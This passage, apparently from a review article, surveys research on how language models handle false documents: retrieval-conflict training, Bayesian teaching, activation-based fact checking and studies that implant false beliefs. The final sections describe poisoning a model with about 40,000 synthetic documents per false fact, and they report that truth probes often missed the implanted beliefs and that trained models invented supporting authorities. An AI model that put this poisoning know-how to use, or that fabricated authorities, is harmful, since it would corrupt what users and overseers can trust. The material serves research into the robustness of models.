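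But the trained model still scored nine points lower on true documents than answering directly from the document did. If 20 of 1,000 documents were false, it would get about six more answers right on the false documents and about 91 fewer on the true ones. It would give more right answers overall only if more than a fifth of the documents were false.

The training also could not supply knowledge that the model lacked. Llama 3 8B knew only 19.3% of the answers to the ClashEval questions, and training raised its accuracy when given false documents only from 11.3% to 13.3%. Stronger models may need the training less. GPT-4o's combined score rose by as much as 24.2 points without further training when it was told that the document might be wrong and left to decide how much to trust it.

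One question was which city Richard Daley had governed as mayor for 21 years. Before training, the model correctly stated that Richard J. Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then accepted a false document's answer, Philadelphia, partly because the document was so detailed. After training, it answered Chicago. Since the untrained model had already produced the correct facts, it lacked a sound way of weighing them against the document.

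### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

Qiu and colleagues found that language models depart further from Bayes' rule than people do, and then tried to teach this weighing directly. In their main task, a model recommends flights to a simulated user whose preferences it does not know. In each round it picks one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The researchers train the model to imitate the picks of a small program that does the same task by applying Bayes' rule exactly, a method they call Bayesian teaching.

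The program often guesses wrong in the early rounds, but its wrong guesses are useful training examples. If a user chooses a flight that is both cheap and direct, nobody can yet tell which quality mattered, so a good guesser keeps both possibilities open. A model trained only on the user's true choices learns from answers that no one could have worked out from the evidence so far. Training on the program's guesses, called Bayesian teaching, worked better than training on the correct answers, and the improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

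This is real transfer, but to tasks with the same structure, in which a user's choices gradually reveal fixed preferences. Those choices are also honest evidence, though somewhat inconsistent. A model checking plausibility has to consider how often pages like the one it is reading are false. The same approach could cover this if the ideal program also estimated how reliable its sources are, but success with flights and hotels does not show that a model would learn to do so.

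### A planned world of false pages for research agents

Research agents could in principle learn to check claims by training among planted falsehoods. *MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes building an artificial web for this from a collection of about 32 million pages. Some documents would change over time. For example, a preprint might report a finding, a correction might withdraw it, and a later study might confirm it with reservations. Other pages would imitate respected journals but contain false claims, and still others would include a single false paragraph among true ones.

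The agent's reward would combine four parts:

reward = a × correct answer + b × efficient search + c × reflection + d × variety of searches

The weights a to d add up to 1. Reflection includes recognising that an earlier search was unproductive and changing strategy. Variety means not repeating the same query or returning to the same sites.

All of this is still a design, and the paper describes its experiments as planned and its training curves as projected. Its targets are 73.0% on GAIA (a test for AI assistants), a 20% improvement in resisting misinformation, and half as many repetitive searches. The 71.3% GAIA score it uses for comparison was measured, but on LiteResearcher, an earlier system trained without planted falsehoods.

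The efficiency reward could work against the paper's aim. Agents in the earlier tests often stopped searching too soon after finding a false page, and this reward falls with every search beyond the expected minimum. If the first page is true, checking it lowers the agent's reward without making its answer any more correct. The agent would therefore learn to check pages only if false ones misled it often enough in training, and it might then check too much on the ordinary web. Yu and colleagues recognise a related danger, that unfairly deceptive pages could make agents too sceptical of legitimate information.

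### Reading a verdict from inside the model

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small program to read its internal activations. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of judging a single claim from background knowledge alone, using nine datasets and three small models. Some methods use the probabilities of the words in the claim, one asks the model whether the claim is true, and others read the activations.

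Their own method, INTRA, belongs to the last group. For each layer in the middle third of the model, it takes a weighted average of the activations for all the words in a claim, and a simple classifier turns this average into a probability that the claim is true. A final formula combines the probabilities from these layers. On the Llama model, INTRA scored 77.7 with the middle layers, but only 65.3 with the first layers and 68.0 with the last. The score is the chance, as a percentage, that a method ranks a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 50.

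The researchers trained INTRA and most of the other classifiers on claims from a single dataset, PopQA, so we can see how well they transfer to other datasets. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with averages calculated from the published scores.

| Method | New PopQA claims | Average of the other eight datasets | Real-world claims (AVeriTeC) | Claims in 25 languages (X-Fact) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
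| INTRA | 89 | 76 | 67 | 57 |
| SAPLMA, which reads one layer | 89 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| Probability of the claim's wording | 78 | 71 | 67 | 54 |
| Asking the model | 73 | 75 | 63 | 52 |
| Asking the model, with search results | 73 | 78 | 74 | 73 |

INTRA beat asking the model by more than 16 points on PopQA, but by only about one point on average across the other eight datasets, so most of the benefit of training did not carry over to new kinds of claim. The older classifier, SAPLMA, did worse than the untrained methods on those eight datasets. On Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, two older classifiers scored higher on average than INTRA.

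If the ratings given to true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, a score of 89 means catching about 54% of false claims at a 5% false-alarm rate, and a score of 67 means catching about 15%. INTRA would therefore miss most falsehoods among the real-world claims, which fact-checkers had examined, unless its users accepted many more false alarms. Searching helped considerably with these claims, perhaps because it found the published fact-checks.

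INTRA was the best method at every level of popularity, including the lowest, on PopQA, which records how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page. Methods based on word probabilities failed on the rarest subjects, presumably because an unfamiliar name is improbable whether or not the claim about it is true. Asking the model did relatively well on rare subjects, but its advantage shrank as popularity increased. On a separate set of obscure facts, INTRA and asking the model were practically tied, at 73.5 and 73.8.

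However, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the PopQA claims by answering questions, so the false ones are its own mistakes rather than fabrications. A classifier trained on them may partly learn to recognise Llama's guesses. That is useful for catching a model's errors, but it may work less well on claims that a person invents, because the person may choose a subject on which the model is usually accurate, or invent the same answer that the model would guess.

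INTRA's main practical advantage is speed. It took about 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.95 seconds for prompting the model with search results. A system could therefore score every retrieved claim with INTRA and run further searches only to check the most suspicious ones.

### Judgement, memory or style

A model can score well on false documents without judging their plausibility. It may have learned to favour its memory over the document, or to recognise the style of the fakes it trained on. Either habit would work on a test that resembled the training data, so researchers need tests in which these habits produce wrong answers.

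True documents that correct a model's mistakes can test whether it has merely learned to trust its memory. Knowledgeable-R1 and the model trained by Huang and colleagues both did reasonably well on this test. Knowledgeable-R1 lost three points on it but gained 33 elsewhere, while Huang and colleagues' model improved on both true and false documents. Neither result fits a model that has only learned to distrust documents.

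In another test, the Knowledgeable-R1 researchers repeated their training with 25% and 1% false documents instead of 50%, using questions that require several steps of reasoning.

| False documents in training | Ordinary training: true / false | Knowledgeable-R1: true / false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 77.6% / 26.9% | 75.1% / 43.9% |
| 25% | 74.9% / 20.0% | 73.8% / 29.3% |
| 1% | 73.6% / 14.3% | 72.1% / 17.3% |

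They conclude from the last row that the model learns a genuine decision boundary rather than the share of false documents. The evidence for this is weak, because the advantage on false documents shrinks from 17 points to three, as it would if the model had mostly learned how much to trust documents in general. Having fewer false examples to learn from could also explain part of the drop. But if only 1% of documents were also false in actual use, ordinary training would give more correct answers, about 73.0% compared with 71.6%.

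The researchers also increased the number of misleading passages from one to eight, and the model's accuracy fell only from 43.9% to 40.1%. This is a good result if the passages come from one source, but if eight independent sources agreed, a sensible reader would begin to doubt their own memory. A model that ignored every passage contradicting it would pass this test too, so the test needs a counterpart in which several independent, true passages contradict the model.

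Some of the improvement must have come from something other than the model's original knowledge. On the same questions, Knowledgeable-R1 was right 43.9% of the time with a false document and 36.7% with no document, while the untrained model had scored 25.9%. The false documents evidently helped. They may have contained true facts that were useful for the other steps of the question, or signs of what the program had changed, like the joke names in ClashEval that revealed the real ones.

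One way to check whether a detector has only learned to recognise a style is to test it on fakes made by a different method. Hong and colleagues took their detector's success on TriviaQA, a question set it had not trained on, as a sign that it did not rely on shortcuts. But the same program had altered the passages in both sets, so a shortcut would have transferred too. In a more informative comparison, they trained detectors on swapped names, on machine rewrites, or on both, and concluded that handling both kinds requires training on both. A detector that judged whether claims were true should not need separate training on each kind of fake.

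Falsehoods written by people are a harder test, and Huang and colleagues collected some from Reddit. GPT-4o selected posts with apparent factual errors and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, and human annotators checked the results. With these false posts, training raised Llama's accuracy from 43.8% to 71.6%, close to the 76.7% it scored with no document. With true documents, its accuracy went from 86.4% to 87.5%. This is the best evidence that training can teach a model to do more than recognize the style of machine-made fakes. However, most of the posts probably contain honest mistakes rather than inventions, and the model could already answer most of the questions correctly without a document.

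A simple control would be to have the model that writes the false passages also rewrite true ones without changing their facts. A detector of falsehoods should accept the rewritten passages, while a detector of machine writing would flag them. Hong and colleagues did not rewrite their genuine passages, so their results don't show which kind of detector they had built.

### False facts in the background knowledge

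All of these methods assume that what the model remembers is mostly true. But background knowledge also comes from documents, and people who spread false pages can get them into training data as well as search results. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how firmly a model can come to hold a false belief, and how much this depends on the belief's plausibility.

For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact. The facts fell into four groups:

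- invented events after the model's training cut-off, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025;
- invented events before the cut-off, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- blatant falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

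The training worked well for most of the believable false facts. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher figure when it wrote software for an oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. When the researchers told models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, the models' belief in the false facts fell only slightly. Models also defended these facts in debates with another model. In a separate test with Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made little difference.

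Belief in blatant falsehoods was more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Instilling this belief also took more documents, and more varied ones. Belief in the more plausible claims was already high after about 10,000 documents, while belief in the blatant falsehoods kept growing beyond that.

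The researchers also tried to predict which facts the model would come to believe. The model's rating of a fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a fairly weak predictor. The probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training was a much better one, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. As in ClashEval, prior knowledge protected the model mainly against claims far from what it already believed.

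Belief in the false fact was about as strong whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Agreement among the documents and a clear statement of the false fact strengthened belief most. Under Bayes' rule, 40,000 documents from a single source should count as little more evidence than one, but in training they seem to have counted as corroboration.

This experiment doesn't show how many false web pages it would take to mislead a commercial model. Half of the documents in the extra training were about a single fact. By contrast, a few thousand pages would be a tiny part of the text a company collects, and many true pages might contradict them.

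Once a model has taken on a false belief, it will judge correct pages implausible. Reading its activations may not reveal the error. Slocum and colleagues applied an ordinary truth classifier to the trained models, and for most facts it labelled the false version true and the true version false. A stricter classifier, trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge, did expose most of the falsehoods. The researchers had also implanted true facts in the same way, to make sure that this classifier was not just detecting machine-written training text. However, fabricated news stories make claims about invented events, and the stricter classifier missed all of the invented events after the cut-off and three of the five before it.

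Training can also make a model accept false claims it has never seen. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a small Qwen model that learned to treat statements in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Before training, it did this with 9% of new false statements, and otherwise rejected them or mentioned that they came from the prompt. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model sometimes invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated.

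The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the computations of the model's middle layers. In the original model, these words appeared when it processed a false statement, but in the trained model they appeared no more often for false statements than for true ones. A detector that relied on this signal would probably stop working. Models trained in the older way, on thousands of documents about one false fact, also lost much of their ability to tell real names from invented ones, an ability a model would need to doubt a disease like bixonimania.
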